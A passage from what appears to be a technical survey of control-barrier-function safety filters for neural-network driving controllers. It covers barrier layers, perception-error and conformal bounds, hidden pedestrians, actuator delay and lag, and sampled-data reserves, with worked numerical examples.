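| Network without barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Network with barrier layer | 28% | 0.55 m |
| The same, with the true obstacle and vehicle state | 3% | 0.61 m |

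The difference between 28% and 3% is the most useful result in the paper. The layer enforces its constraint around the network's estimate of where the obstacle is, so if the network places a car on the wrong side of the lane, the layer steers around the wrong spot. Crashes became much more frequent when the obstacle's estimated sideways position was far off. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining 3% to a possible mismatch between the model and the simulated car, and to what happens between control steps.

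They also drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered test road. Most obstacles were virtual and added to the camera image, though a few runs used a real parked car. In one example, the network without the layer failed to avoid the car in front, while the version with the layer got past it. These tests show that the system runs on a real vehicle, but there were too few to estimate a crash rate.

If the barrier condition conflicts with the actuator limits during training, the QP has no solution and training stops. Xiao and colleagues leave the limits out until training is over, assuming the network has by then learned commands that respect them. With the limits back in place, an unfamiliar image can still produce a QP without a solution.

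The 2026 design by Zhao and colleagues keeps the constraints inside the network without using a QP solver. One network proposes a command and another sets the decay rate. If the proposal breaks a constraint, the program calculates a list of corrected commands, each of which meets one constraint or a group of constraints exactly. It discards those that violate any other constraint and uses the remaining command nearest to the proposal. For a car with two commands and ten constraints, this means checking at most 55 candidates. The paper's lighter version doesn't reduce that number, because it skips only groups of intermediate size, which exist only when there are three or more commands.

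The corrected command can jump when another candidate becomes the nearest, so the usual theorem for Lipschitz controllers does not apply. Zhao and colleagues instead prove invariance for discontinuous controllers. They assume that the CBF is valid, that the state is known exactly, and that some permitted command exists at every state for the learned decay rate. The last assumption is strong because nothing in the basic design prevents the second network from outputting a negative rate, which would require the margin to grow even where the vehicle cannot increase it.

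In the point-robot test, the trained design had no violations and a score of 226 for deviation from the desired command. A QP filter scored 379 with a well-chosen fixed rate and 1,095 with a poor one. Computing time fell only from 13.6 to 11.3 seconds per test. The second test used a fixed-wing aircraft, and no test used a car.

### When the network outputs a path

Many end-to-end driving systems, which use one network to turn sensor readings into a driving decision, output a planned path. A barrier filter cannot check a path directly because its condition applies to the current acceleration and steering. The simplest way to connect the two is to use a tracking controller to convert the path into u_nom, which then passes through the filter.

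The order matters because a tracking controller placed after the filter could undo the correction. The two can also conflict over time. If the planned speed is 20 m/s and the filter holds the car to 15 m/s, the car is 15 m behind its plan after three seconds. A controller that tracks positions at fixed times will then command more and more acceleration, and the car will surge forward as soon as the filter allows it. To prevent this, the planner should start each new path from the car's actual position and speed, or the tracking controller should follow the path's shape but not its timing.

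*Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines waypoint tracking and obstacle avoidance in one optimisation. A network takes input from three cameras and a lidar and outputs waypoints, a map of obstacles, the state of traffic lights and the probability that the car is at a junction. A predictive controller then chooses commands that follow the waypoints, with a penalty for each obstacle that grows as the car approaches it. At a junction, the controller triples the weight on obstacles and cuts the weight on waypoints to a third, so the car can drive around a blockage. Vehicle dynamics and actuator limits are hard constraints.

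Obstacle distance is only a penalty in the objective here, so a strong enough waypoint-tracking term can outweigh it, and the controller lacks the safety guarantee that a barrier condition provides. A designer could add the discrete-time barrier condition as a hard constraint at each predicted step, but would then have to ensure that the optimisation always has a solution.

Both Zhou's controller and Xiao's barrier layer take obstacle positions from the driving network. An object that the network fails to detect is therefore absent from both the plan and the safety check. A filter that measures the gap with its own radar avoids this shared failure, and it also works with a network that outputs only a path.

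### Should the filter know how confident the network is?

An ordinary filter treats the network as a black box, so it brakes as early when the network is on a familiar straight road as when it is in an unfamiliar situation. Borquez and Fisac propose using the network's confidence to choose among several filter settings, all of which are safe under the filter's assumptions.

The experiment used a simulated F1TENTH car, a small racing car that steers by lidar. The driving network had trained on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. The same lidar scans were used to train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

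The filter simulates braking with the wheels straight, turned fully left and turned fully right, and takes the margin h from whichever of these three backup manoeuvres leaves the most clearance. The confidence score sets λ, the share of h that the car may use up per step, from 0.08 at no confidence to 0.55 at full confidence. With 1 m of margin, the car may therefore lose up to 8 cm in one step at no confidence and up to 55 cm at full confidence. Since the condition keeps h nonnegative for any λ between 0 and 1, λ can change at every step without invalidating the proof.

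The tests took place on three harder tracks with sharp corners and right turns. The filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05, but for half of the tests Borquez and Fisac lowered the real value to 0.6 without changing the model. They ran each method for 60 laps per condition.

| Filter | Crashes at nominal friction | Lap time | Crashes at reduced friction | Lap time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
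| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Conservative, λ = 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive, λ = 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The permissive filter also ran out of time on two laps at reduced friction. The modulated filter was as fast as the permissive one at nominal friction and as safe as the conservative one at reduced friction. The fixed conservative filter also prevented every crash, so the modulated filter improved on it only in lap time, by 1.2 seconds per lap at nominal friction and 0.5 seconds at reduced friction. Sixty laps without a crash are still compatible with a true rate of about one crash in 20 laps.

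The autoencoder cannot measure friction. Its confidence was low at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be the places where low friction made the filter's model wrong. On a familiar bend with fresh ice that the lidar does not register, confidence would stay high and the filter would use its permissive setting, with which the vehicle had crashed. Borquez and Fisac state this overlap between unfamiliar surroundings and model error as a condition of their hypothesis, and they call the results preliminary.

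Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use confidence in a way that weakens the guarantee more in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. They train five critics and measure uncertainty by how much the critics disagree about the worst quarter of outcomes and how widely those outcomes vary. This uncertainty sets a slack term δ in the barrier condition. Below the 95th percentile of uncertainty, the slack is positive and loosens the condition. Above it, the condition becomes stricter than normal, and above the 97.5th percentile it tightens twice as fast. Another network corrects errors in the predicted change of h.

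The filter is therefore looser than the standard condition in roughly 19 of 20 decisions. By the same calculation as for Cheng's slack, a constant slack of δ allows h to fall to −δ/λ, which is −10δ with the paper's λ of 0.1. Even when the filter's assumptions hold, a wrong confidence score can compromise safety in this design, whereas in Borquez and Fisac's it only causes delay.

Li and colleagues loosened the condition because their fixed filters often kept the car from crossing a simulated intersection without traffic lights. In more than 80% of runs, the car stood still or barely moved until time ran out. The filter was also active during training, so the network seldom crossed the intersection and had little experience to learn from. The next table shows the results for one type of barrier. Violations are runs that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule.

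| Controller | Reached the goal, normal traffic | Violations | Reached the goal, dense left turn | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 15.5% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
| Filter set by uncertainty | 92.3% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 7.9% |

The adaptive filter halved the unfiltered network's violations without reducing its progress, but the remaining 7.9% is far from a safety guarantee. Even the fixed filter had violations, though its car hardly moved. The barrier assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, and Li and colleagues leave conflicts with the actuator limits to future work. For a car that needs a safety proof, it would be safer to use their uncertainty score to adjust λ within a valid barrier, as Borquez and Fisac do, and never to let δ rise above zero.

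## Allowing for perception errors and unpredictable road users

Most of the filters described so far compute their limit from the true gap and speeds, but a real car only has estimates. Suppose the sensors report the values from the running example, a gap of 40 m with the rear car travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s, but the gap is really 38 m and the front car is travelling at 14.5 m/s. With γ = 1, the filter permits an acceleration of at most −0.56 m/s². The true margin is 2 m, so it should shrink by at most 2 m per second, but at that limit it shrinks by 4.5 m per second. The log looks normal because the filter computes both h and h' from the same wrong numbers. If the errors persist and the network keeps asking for more speed, the car settles 2.5 m short of the required headway.

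The remedy is to apply the barrier condition to the worst state that the measurement allows. If the gap may be wrong by up to 2 m and the front car's speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the worst case is a margin of 2 m and a closing speed of 5.5 m/s:

u ≤ (2 − 5.5)/1.8 = −1.94 m/s²

This command meets the true condition whenever the true state lies within those bounds. In steady traffic, it adds 2.5 m to the following distance. It also brings the filter closer to its braking limit. With a 3 m error bound on the gap, it would require 2.5 m/s² of braking, slightly more than the comfort limit of 2.45 m/s².

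### A reserve for every state within the error bound

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, turn this idea into a general condition. A camera delivers an image, a learned function converts it into an estimate x̂ of the state, and the true state x lies within a distance ε of x̂. The derivation has three steps:

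1. Write c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)). The command is safe if c is nonnegative at the true state.
2. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Moving from x̂ to any state within ε changes c by at most ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).
3. If c is at least that large at x̂, it is nonnegative at the true state.

The filter therefore enforces

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖)

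A function h is a *measurement-robust control barrier function* (MR-CBF) if there is always a command that meets this condition with strict inequality. The condition includes the ‖u‖ term because an error in the state estimate also makes the effect of the command uncertain. For example, the same steering command turns a fast car more quickly than a slow one, so an error in the speed estimate matters more when the command is large.

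With two commands, ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, so the permitted region has a curved boundary, which a QP's linear constraints cannot describe. The region is still convex, and the problem becomes a *second-order cone program*, which also has fast solvers. With a single command, ‖u‖ is |u|, which two linear constraints can express, so a QP is enough.

The general formula can make the reserve larger than necessary. In the running example, L_g h is −1.8 everywhere, so L₃ is zero. If the car knows its own speed exactly, L₁ and L₂ are both 1, and the combined error has length √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06. The reserve is then 4.12 m/s instead of the 2.5 m/s from the direct calculation, and the limit drops to −2.85 m/s². The reserve grows because the formula counts the full error twice, although the gap affects only α(h) and the front car's speed affects only L_f h.

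### When no command is robust enough

Suppose the filter pushes the command in the direction that helps most. Each unit of command then adds ‖L_g h‖ to the left-hand side and εL₃ to the right. If the gain is larger than the cost, a strong enough command always works, at least under the assumption of unlimited commands that Dean and colleagues make. If it is not, a stronger command only makes things worse. The best choice is u = 0, and the condition holds only if the car's natural motion is already safe enough. Some command therefore exists whenever

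ε < max{ ‖L_g h‖/L₃, (L_f h + α(h))/(L₁ + L₂) }

with all terms evaluated at the estimate. To evaluate them at true states instead, the designer has to halve the tolerable error, because the estimate may itself be ε away. This version is useful before anyone has trained a perception network, because it shows where in the safe set the network has to be accurate. With real brakes, the filter runs out of commands at smaller errors than the formula suggests. Adding slack restores a solution but gives up the guarantee, as it does in an ordinary filter.

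Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. A network-like regression model estimated its pitch angle from camera images. The Segway left the safe set under the standard filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. The robust run assumed an error of at most 0.2, but the actual error reached 0.201, so strictly speaking the theorem did not cover that run.

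Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the condition with a simulated backup manoeuvre and ran it 250 times a second on a real Segway. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m away and estimated its position with a stereo camera. The researchers set the error bound at 0.4 m using motion-capture recordings. With the standard filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position stayed safe. With the robust filter, both the true and estimated positions stayed safe. However, they took some of the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope among sampled states, so the reserve would be too small if the slope were steeper between samples.

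### Combining measurements over time

An MR-CBF assumes that one measurement is enough to determine the state. A single image of the car in front does not reveal its speed, so real vehicles use an *observer*, a program that estimates the state from a vehicle model and a series of measurements. *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2022) shows why the filter and the observer have to be designed together. In its simulation of a simple vehicle with a noise-free position sensor, an ordinary barrier filter let the vehicle break the safety limit because the observer's speed estimate had not yet converged.

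One of their two designs uses an observer with a known error bound M(t) that shrinks over time. The design keeps h(x̂) above M(t) multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of h, which ensures that h is nonnegative at the true state. If M shrinks faster than the decay rate γ, the condition on the command doesn't need to include the bound, which matters only at the start. For instance, a 2 m error that decays at 3 per second shrinks to 10 cm after one second. Persistent sensor noise prevents this simplification because M then levels off above zero.

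The other design works with any observer that supplies a set of possible states, such as a box or an ellipse. The filter computes the lowest value of L_f h + α(h) over the set, minus a reserve for disturbances, and the range of each component of L_g h. It then chooses a command that meets the barrier condition for the worst combination. In the running example, this reproduces the limit of −1.94 m/s². The problem remains a QP if the set is small enough to determine whether each command raises or lowers h. The proof again assumes unlimited commands.

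Agrawal and Panagou gave a small quadrotor a figure-of-eight path that crossed a physical barrier. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor slowed down but still hit the barrier. With the box-based design, it stayed clear. Their error bound was the observer's 99.8% confidence region for the true state. At ten independent estimates per second, the true state would lie outside such a region about once every 50 seconds, but the deterministic theorem holds only if this never happens.

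All of these designs except the simplified one require a value for the size of the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a robust barrier that can be constructed without this value and tests it in simulation.

### A barrier learned from expert driving

In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learn the barrier function h from the measurements and commands of an expert that drove safely, with margins for errors in both the measurements and the vehicle model. Training pushes h above zero at states well inside the data and below zero at states on the edge of the data, so the safe set stays within the region the expert visited. The expert's command must satisfy the robust barrier condition at every recorded state, which shows that a safe command exists there. If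 the data are dense enough and the Lipschitz constants small enough, the condition also holds between the recorded states.

They tested this on lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a conventional steering controller with access to the true state, and h was a network with two layers of 32 and 16 neurons. In the camera version, an 18-layer network estimated one of the four state variables, the car's sideways distance from its path. The other three (the speed, the heading error and the state of the speed controller) came directly from the simulator.

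Lindemann and colleagues set the measurement error bound to 0.1 and the Lipschitz constants to 1 by hand. The theorem requires true upper bounds, so the trained barrier has not been proved robust. On a course not used for training, one run ended in a collision even though the filter received the exact state. Relative to the expert, the car strayed further from its path with camera images than with the exact state.

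### Where an error bound can come from

A radar's manufacturer may specify its largest range error, and engineers can check that limit on a bench. No similar specification exists for a neural network that processes images, because nobody can list all the images it will receive.

A designer can instead relate the error to the training data. Dean and colleagues use a bound of the form

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n

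where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of the current state, L describes how fast the relation between images and states can change, and σ reflects noise in the training labels. To halve the second term, the designer needs four times as many examples nearby. Together with the formula for the tolerable error, this determines how many images to collect in each part of the safe set. The bound comes from a simple method that averages over similar images, and there it holds with high probability at one fixed state. Extending it to the whole safe set takes more work, and neural networks do not come with such a bound at all.

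*Conformal prediction* needs no knowledge of the network's internals, only a set of labelled examples that the network did not train on:

1. Compute the network's error on each of the N examples.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound.

With 999 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is the 950th smallest error. By the theorem, the next error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ if all the errors, including the next one, are independent and come from the same distribution. This is because the next error is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 positions in the sorted list, and 950 of them are at or below the bound. For a failure rate of one in a million, the designer needs at least 999,999 examples. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite.

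### What the coverage means

The 95% is an average over situations and over possible sets of examples, so it does not apply to each kind of scene separately. If 90% of driving takes place by day, a bound that holds 99% of the time by day and only 60% of the time at night still holds about 95% of the time overall. In a car driven only at night, the perception error would exceed the bound in four out of ten frames.

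A car also uses one fixed set of examples for its whole life, and that set may by chance be unrepresentative. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, therefore use a stricter version that raises the level 1 − δ by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). With probability at least 1 − β, the examples then give a bound that covers 1 − δ of future cases. For N = 1,000 and β = 1%, the increase is 4.8 percentage points, so a designer who wants 95% coverage has to use the 999th smallest of the 1,000 errors. For 99% coverage at the same confidence, the designer needs more than 23,000 examples.

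The guarantee weakens when conditions shift, because new errors no longer come from the same distribution as the examples. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) describes conformal guarantees as valid for "in-distribution problems". Snow, a repositioned camera or a foreign city can make errors larger than the examples suggest, and the formula does not detect this. Independent examples are also hard to collect, since a thousand consecutive video frames may show only a handful of different situations. The filter also changes the distribution, because it keeps the car in places where the car that collected the examples may rarely have driven.

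Adaptive bounds, like the one in Huriot and colleagues' learned filter, can follow gradual changes in conditions but adjust only after errors have occurred. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines such bounds with barrier conditions and predictive control.

### From one step to a whole drive

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance that it holds for H steps in a row is then at least

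(1 − δ)^H

The next table applies this bound to a filter that makes ten decisions per second.

| Chance of failure per step | One second | One minute | One hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 55% | practically 0 |
| one in a million | 99.999% | 99.94% | 96.5% |

These are guaranteed minimums, and the real chances are usually better. A failed step only means that the margin shrank faster than allowed, which is harmless if plenty of margin is left. But a 95% bound on each prediction guarantees almost nothing over a minute. A 99% guarantee over an hour requires a δ of about 1 in 3.6 million. With the correction Lee and colleagues use and 99% confidence in the examples, that would take roughly 100 trillion examples.

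Another kind of bound uses the average change in the margin. Suppose that h never exceeds M and that, at every safe state, the expected next margin is at least (1 − λ)h. The probability of staying safe for H steps is then at least

(h(x₀)/M)·(1 − λ)^H

The proof tracks the quantity M − (1 − λ)^(H−k)·h(x_k) from step k = 0 to H. This quantity is never negative, does not grow on average, and exceeds M if h becomes negative. Ville's inequality, a standard result on random processes, limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches M to at most its starting value divided by M.

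The condition is easy to meet, but the bound is weak because a condition on the average margin cannot rule out a rare, sudden loss of the whole margin. With λ = 0.01 and the largest possible starting margin, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 90% over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. If the car starts with only 40% of the largest margin, the guarantee is at most 40%, however small λ is.

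### Drivers who brake without warning

Even perfect sensors cannot measure what the driver in front will do next. The cautious approach is to assume that the driver will brake as hard as physically possible. In the earlier example of a car approaching a much slower one, this assumption raised the required gap from 58.8 m to 84.2 m.

Lee and colleagues replace the worst case with a conformal bound on the front car's acceleration. Their safety function is the difference between a term that depends only on the rear car and one that depends only on the front car. The filter computes the front car's term one step ahead for each recorded acceleration, sorts the results, and selects the appropriate value. This gives an upper limit on the rear car's acceleration, which the QP enforces. Because the uncertain term does not depend on the command, the coverage applies directly to the barrier condition.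 Lee and colleagues note that earlier conformal methods for moving obstacles and perception errors needed extra assumptions, such as Lipschitz bounds, to derive safety from coverage.

In 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97% met the safety target, although the design required only 85%. The filter permitted 5.9 m/s² more acceleration on average than worst-case enforcement. The gap between 99.97% and 85% suggests that the method is still quite cautious under its own assumptions.

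Those assumptions are the weak point, because the simulation draws the front car's acceleration independently at each 0.1-second step, whereas a real driver who brakes hard will almost certainly still be braking one step later. If hard braking occurs in 1% of steps, the model gives a three-second emergency stop (30 consecutive steps of hard braking) a probability of 1 in 10^60, yet such stops happen every day in real traffic. To cover them, a designer could calibrate on whole braking manoeuvres, counting each as one example.

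The same applies to networks that predict where other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The designer can score each recorded path by its largest prediction error, so that one conformal radius covers the whole path. The filter then keeps the car outside a circle of that radius around each predicted position. But the recorded drivers were reacting to human traffic, and drivers may behave differently around an automated car that always yields.

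### Pedestrians behind parked vans

*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) computes an unsafe region around a pedestrian in real time and imposes high-order barrier conditions on automated vehicles at the intersection. These conditions apply once a vehicle has detected the pedestrian, which may be too late to brake if the pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

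Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, therefore make the filter respond to places where someone could be hiding. The method extends the backup CBF:

1. A sensing program marks every region that the sensors cannot see and encloses each in a polygon.
2. The filter assumes that a hidden person or vehicle could be anywhere in the polygon and could move in any direction at up to a known top speed. For each future instant, it moves the sides of the polygon outwards by the distance that could be covered by then, plus an allowance for the size of both parties and for sensing errors.
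3. It simulates the backup manoeuvre as before, but the path now has to stay outside the growing polygons.

As with the ordinary backup CBF, the QP remains feasible, but only between polygon updates. When a new observation changes the polygons abruptly, the filter must recheck that the current state is recoverable. The guarantee covers every hidden motion within the assumed region and top speed, but not, for example, an electric scooter that exceeds that speed.

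Kim and colleagues compared the filter with five other methods in randomised tests. It had the highest success rate at every obstacle density and needed only milliseconds of computation. They also ran it in simulated urban scenes and on robots, but not on a real car. In the robot tests, the filter slowed the robot before the hidden obstacle came into view.

The top speed assumed for pedestrians can determine whether a car makes any progress. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a van, 2 m to the side of the car's path. The car is 4.5 m long and brakes at 6 m/s². At every moment on the approach, it must be able either to stop before the point where the pedestrian would cross its path or to clear that point before the pedestrian arrives.

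If pedestrians walk at up to 1.4 m/s, the car has 1.43 seconds to clear the point and can pass safely at any steady speed between 15 and 47 km/h. If they may run at 3 m/s, it has only 0.67 seconds, and no steady speed works. At any steady speed, there is a stretch of the approach where the car is too close to stop but too far away to get past in time. A filter with this rule would hold the car behind the van indefinitely. The designer would have to let the car creep past under a different rule, for instance at 1 m/s, where it can stop within 8 cm.

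Conformal bounds on pedestrian speed would loosen the requirement, but would leave a stated probability that a pedestrian exceeds the bound. Choosing that probability means judging how much risk is acceptable, which can't be derived mathematically.

### Objects that the sensors miss

An error bound ε limits how far an estimate may lie from the true value. If the perception system fails to detect a cyclist, there is no estimate for the bound to apply to, and the QP contains no constraint for the cyclist. Increasing ε does not help, because it only widens the margin around detected objects.

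Engineers usually measure perception error as the distance between each detected object and its matching label, which leaves out the objects the network missed. Calibration should count each miss as an infinite error. If the network missed one object in 100, any conformal bound with more than 99% coverage would then be infinite, and the designer would know that no finite reserve is enough.

A second sensor with different weaknesses can detect some of these missed objects. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of objects independently, both miss the same object in 0.01% of cases. But if the radar misses a tenth of the objects that the camera misses, perhaps because of heavy rain, the figure rises tenfold to 0.1%. Two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to miss many of the same objects, so a second network is a poor substitute for a different sensor.

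A designer can also make the filter treat a place as occupied until a sensor has recently measured it as empty, whereas an ordinary filter treats it as free unless the perception system reports an object there. Lidar or radar can often measure whether a place is empty without recognising what an object is, so this default protects against unusual obstacles that a camera network has never learned to classify. However, the car then slows down whenever a sensor is dirty or dazzled, even on an empty road.

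Extra sensors also bring extra false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it responds to false alarms from both, and sudden unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. If it brakes only when both sensors detect the obstacle, it fails to brake for nearly 2% of real objects, about twice as many as with one sensor. A compromise is to slow down gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake fully when both do. The filter must then keep enough extra distance to allow for a late second detection.

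## Allowing for delay, sampling and errors in the vehicle model

Even if a car measures everything exactly, the filter's command takes time to reach the wheels, stays fixed until the next control cycle, and produces a slightly different acceleration from the one in the model. The invariance theorem leaves out these effects. Engineers can correct for each, but every correction makes the filter brake earlier.

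### Predicting across the delay

Suppose the brakes in the running example respond 0.3 seconds after each command. With a margin of 4 m and γ = 1, the filter permits an acceleration of at most −0.56 m/s². By the time the car responds, the margin has dropped to 2.5 m, and the filter's condition allows it to shrink by only 2.5 m per second. At −0.56 m/s², however, it shrinks by 4 m per second. In a driving log, this delay appears as a measured acceleration that lags the commanded one by a constant time.

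The remedy is to apply the barrier condition to the state the car will be in when the command takes effect:

1. Store the commands of the last 0.3 seconds, which have not acted on the car yet.
2. Run the vehicle model forward by 0.3 seconds from the measured state, using those commands.
3. Compute h, L_f h and L_g h at the predicted state and apply the usual condition there.

If the car holds its speed during the delay, the predicted gap is 38.5 m and the limit becomes (2.5 − 5)/1.8 = −1.39 m/s². If the stored commands are all +1 m/s², the car will also be moving slightly faster when the delay ends, and the limit drops to −1.88 m/s².

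The predicted state follows the same equations as a car without delay, so the original proof applies to it. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that a designer can therefore keep an existing filter formula and insert the predicted state. However, the filter cannot affect the first 0.3 seconds, so the theorem has to assume that the car stays safe during that time.

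The prediction also depends on how the front car moves during the delay. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the front car could broadcast its intended acceleration. Without that broadcast, the filter treats the front car's acceleration as constant and the resulting error as a disturbance.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a much longer delay of 1.2 seconds. The car started at 20 m/s, 105 m behind one travelling at 14 m/s, and could brake at up to 1.96 m/s². With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke both the distance rule and the acceleration limit. Using prediction to account for the delay made the car's speed and margin match those of a car without delay. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car broke the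 distance rule, but adding a reserve that grows towards the edge of the safe set prevented this.

### Compensating for slow steering

A delayed actuator does nothing for a while and then carries out the whole command, but many actuators start moving at once and approach the commanded value gradually. Engineers model this gradual response as a *first-order lag*, e' = (u − e)/ξ, where u is the commanded steering, e is the actual steering and ξ is the lag time. After a sudden change in the command, the wheels complete 63% of the change in ξ seconds.

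*Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Vörös and colleagues, 2026) shows how lag can make a lane-keeping filter fail. The simulated car travels at 10 m/s with a steering lag of 0.3 seconds. Its safe set is an ellipse in the plane of sideways position and heading, chosen to keep the whole car body between the lane lines. The filter kept a car without lag inside the ellipse, but the car with lag left it. Lag also raises the relative degree by one, because the command now changes only the steering angle, which then changes the heading.

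Their *lag-compensating* barrier evaluates the old function h at a shifted state:

x̂ = x + ξx'

The shifted state x̂ = x + ξx' is where the car would be after ξ seconds if its state kept changing at the present rate. For steering, let ψ be the heading, V the speed and l the wheelbase, so that ψ' = (V/l)e. The shifted heading is ψ̂ = ψ + ξ(V/l)e. Its derivative is (V/l)e + (V/l)(u − e) = (V/l)u, so the lag cancels. The shifted position also follows the equation for a car without lag, so the old filter formula works with x̂ in place of x.

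This keeps h(x̂) nonnegative, but the lane limits apply to the real state x. The ellipse function is concave, so its graph lies on or below every tangent. This gives h(x̂) ≤ h(x) + ξh'(x). Since h(x̂) ≥ 0, it follows that h' ≥ −h/ξ. This is an ordinary zeroing condition with a decay rate of 1/ξ, so a car that starts with h(x) and h(x̂) nonnegative stays in its lane.

The same shift works for car following. With a lag of 0.3 seconds and zero current acceleration, it gives a limit of −1.39 m/s², the same as for the delay.

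Chen and colleagues compared their barrier with two existing designs. For a *backstepping* barrier, the designer first finds a safe steering law, then subtracts a penalty from h when the actual steering deviates from that law. This barrier kept the car in its lane, but it had the smallest safe region of the three and used larger steering angles. The other design, a high-order barrier, failed. When the car is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the steering command is multiplied by zero in the high-order condition. With the paper's parameter values, no command can then satisfy the condition if the wheels are turned by more than about 2.5°. Close to this state, the filter divides by a number near zero, and in the simulation it commanded an unrealistically large steering angle.

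The lag-compensating barrier adds no parameters to tune, though the designer has to know ξ. The cancellation relies on constant speed, a straight lane and small heading angles, and the evidence comes from simulations. The safe region also shrinks as the lag grows.

### Holding a command between samples

A digital filter computes a command and holds it for a time step T, so it checks the barrier condition only at the start of each step. Suppose the rear car is on the edge of the safe set, with h = 0, and the front car is pulling away at 1.8 m/s. The condition permits an acceleration of 1 m/s², which makes h' zero. But as the rear car speeds up, h' turns negative, and after 0.1 seconds h is −5 mm. With a one-second step it would be −50 cm. A high decay rate γ is more dangerous, because if γT is greater than 1, the condition lets the car use up more than its margin within one step.

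A discrete-time condition can also miss collisions, because a car can clip the corner of an obstacle between two sampled positions that are both clear.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close the gap with a reserve. Let η be the fastest rate at which h' could fall during the step under any allowed command, or zero if it cannot fall. With h positive inside the safe set, their condition at each sampling instant is

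h' ≥ −(λ/T)h + ½Tη, with 0 < λ ≤ 1

The proof follows the margin through the step. After s seconds, h has changed by at least h's − ½ηs². Inserting the condition gives

h(s) ≥ (1 − λs/T)·h(0) + ½ηs(T − s)

Both terms are nonnegative for every s between 0 and T, so the car is safe throughout the step.

In the running example h'' = −u, so η equals the car's greatest acceleration, say 2 m/s². With T = 0.1 s and λ = 0.1, which corresponds to γ = 1, the reserve is 0.1 m/s and the limit drops from −0.56 to −0.61 m/s². The correction is small because the method bounds the change in h directly, whereas an earlier formula multiplied Lipschitz constants by the greatest distance the state could move in one step. For a simulated wheeled robot with 0.1-second steps, the earlier formula required a reserve of about 10^50, while Breeden and colleagues' method required 0.13. Their method also let the robot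 pass through a narrow corridor where the other methods they tested made it stop.

Adding a reserve to the barrier condition helps only if the car can still satisfy the stricter condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted command exists at every sampling instant if the time step is short enough and the car can satisfy the ordinary condition with some margin at every safe state. For car following, the conservative barrier h_C leaves this margin, but the exact barrier h_B does not when the car is closing fast on the one ahead.

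Filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre can include sampling in the simulation. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) updates the simulated backup command only once per time step, as the car's computer would, so the certified set contains only states from which this stepwise manoeuvre works.

### A bounded violation under disturbance

Some differences between the model and the car are too complicated to predict. Suppose that the car executes u + d instead of u, where d is an unknown disturbance no larger than δ. One option is to reserve ‖L_g h‖δ for the worst case, which keeps the original safe set invariant but requires a value for δ. *Input-to-state safety* instead asks how far the car can leave the safe set for a disturbance of any given size. The filter enforces a stricter condition on the h' that its model predicts:

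L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

Here ε is a positive number that the designer chooses, and a smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The disturbance lowers the true h' by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, so h' ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε − ‖L_g h‖δ.
2. Completing the square shows that the last two terms together are never less than −εδ²/4, whatever the value of L_g h.
3. Therefore h' ≥ −γ(h + εδ²/(4γ)). This is a zeroing condition for the function h + εδ²/(4γ), so that function stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

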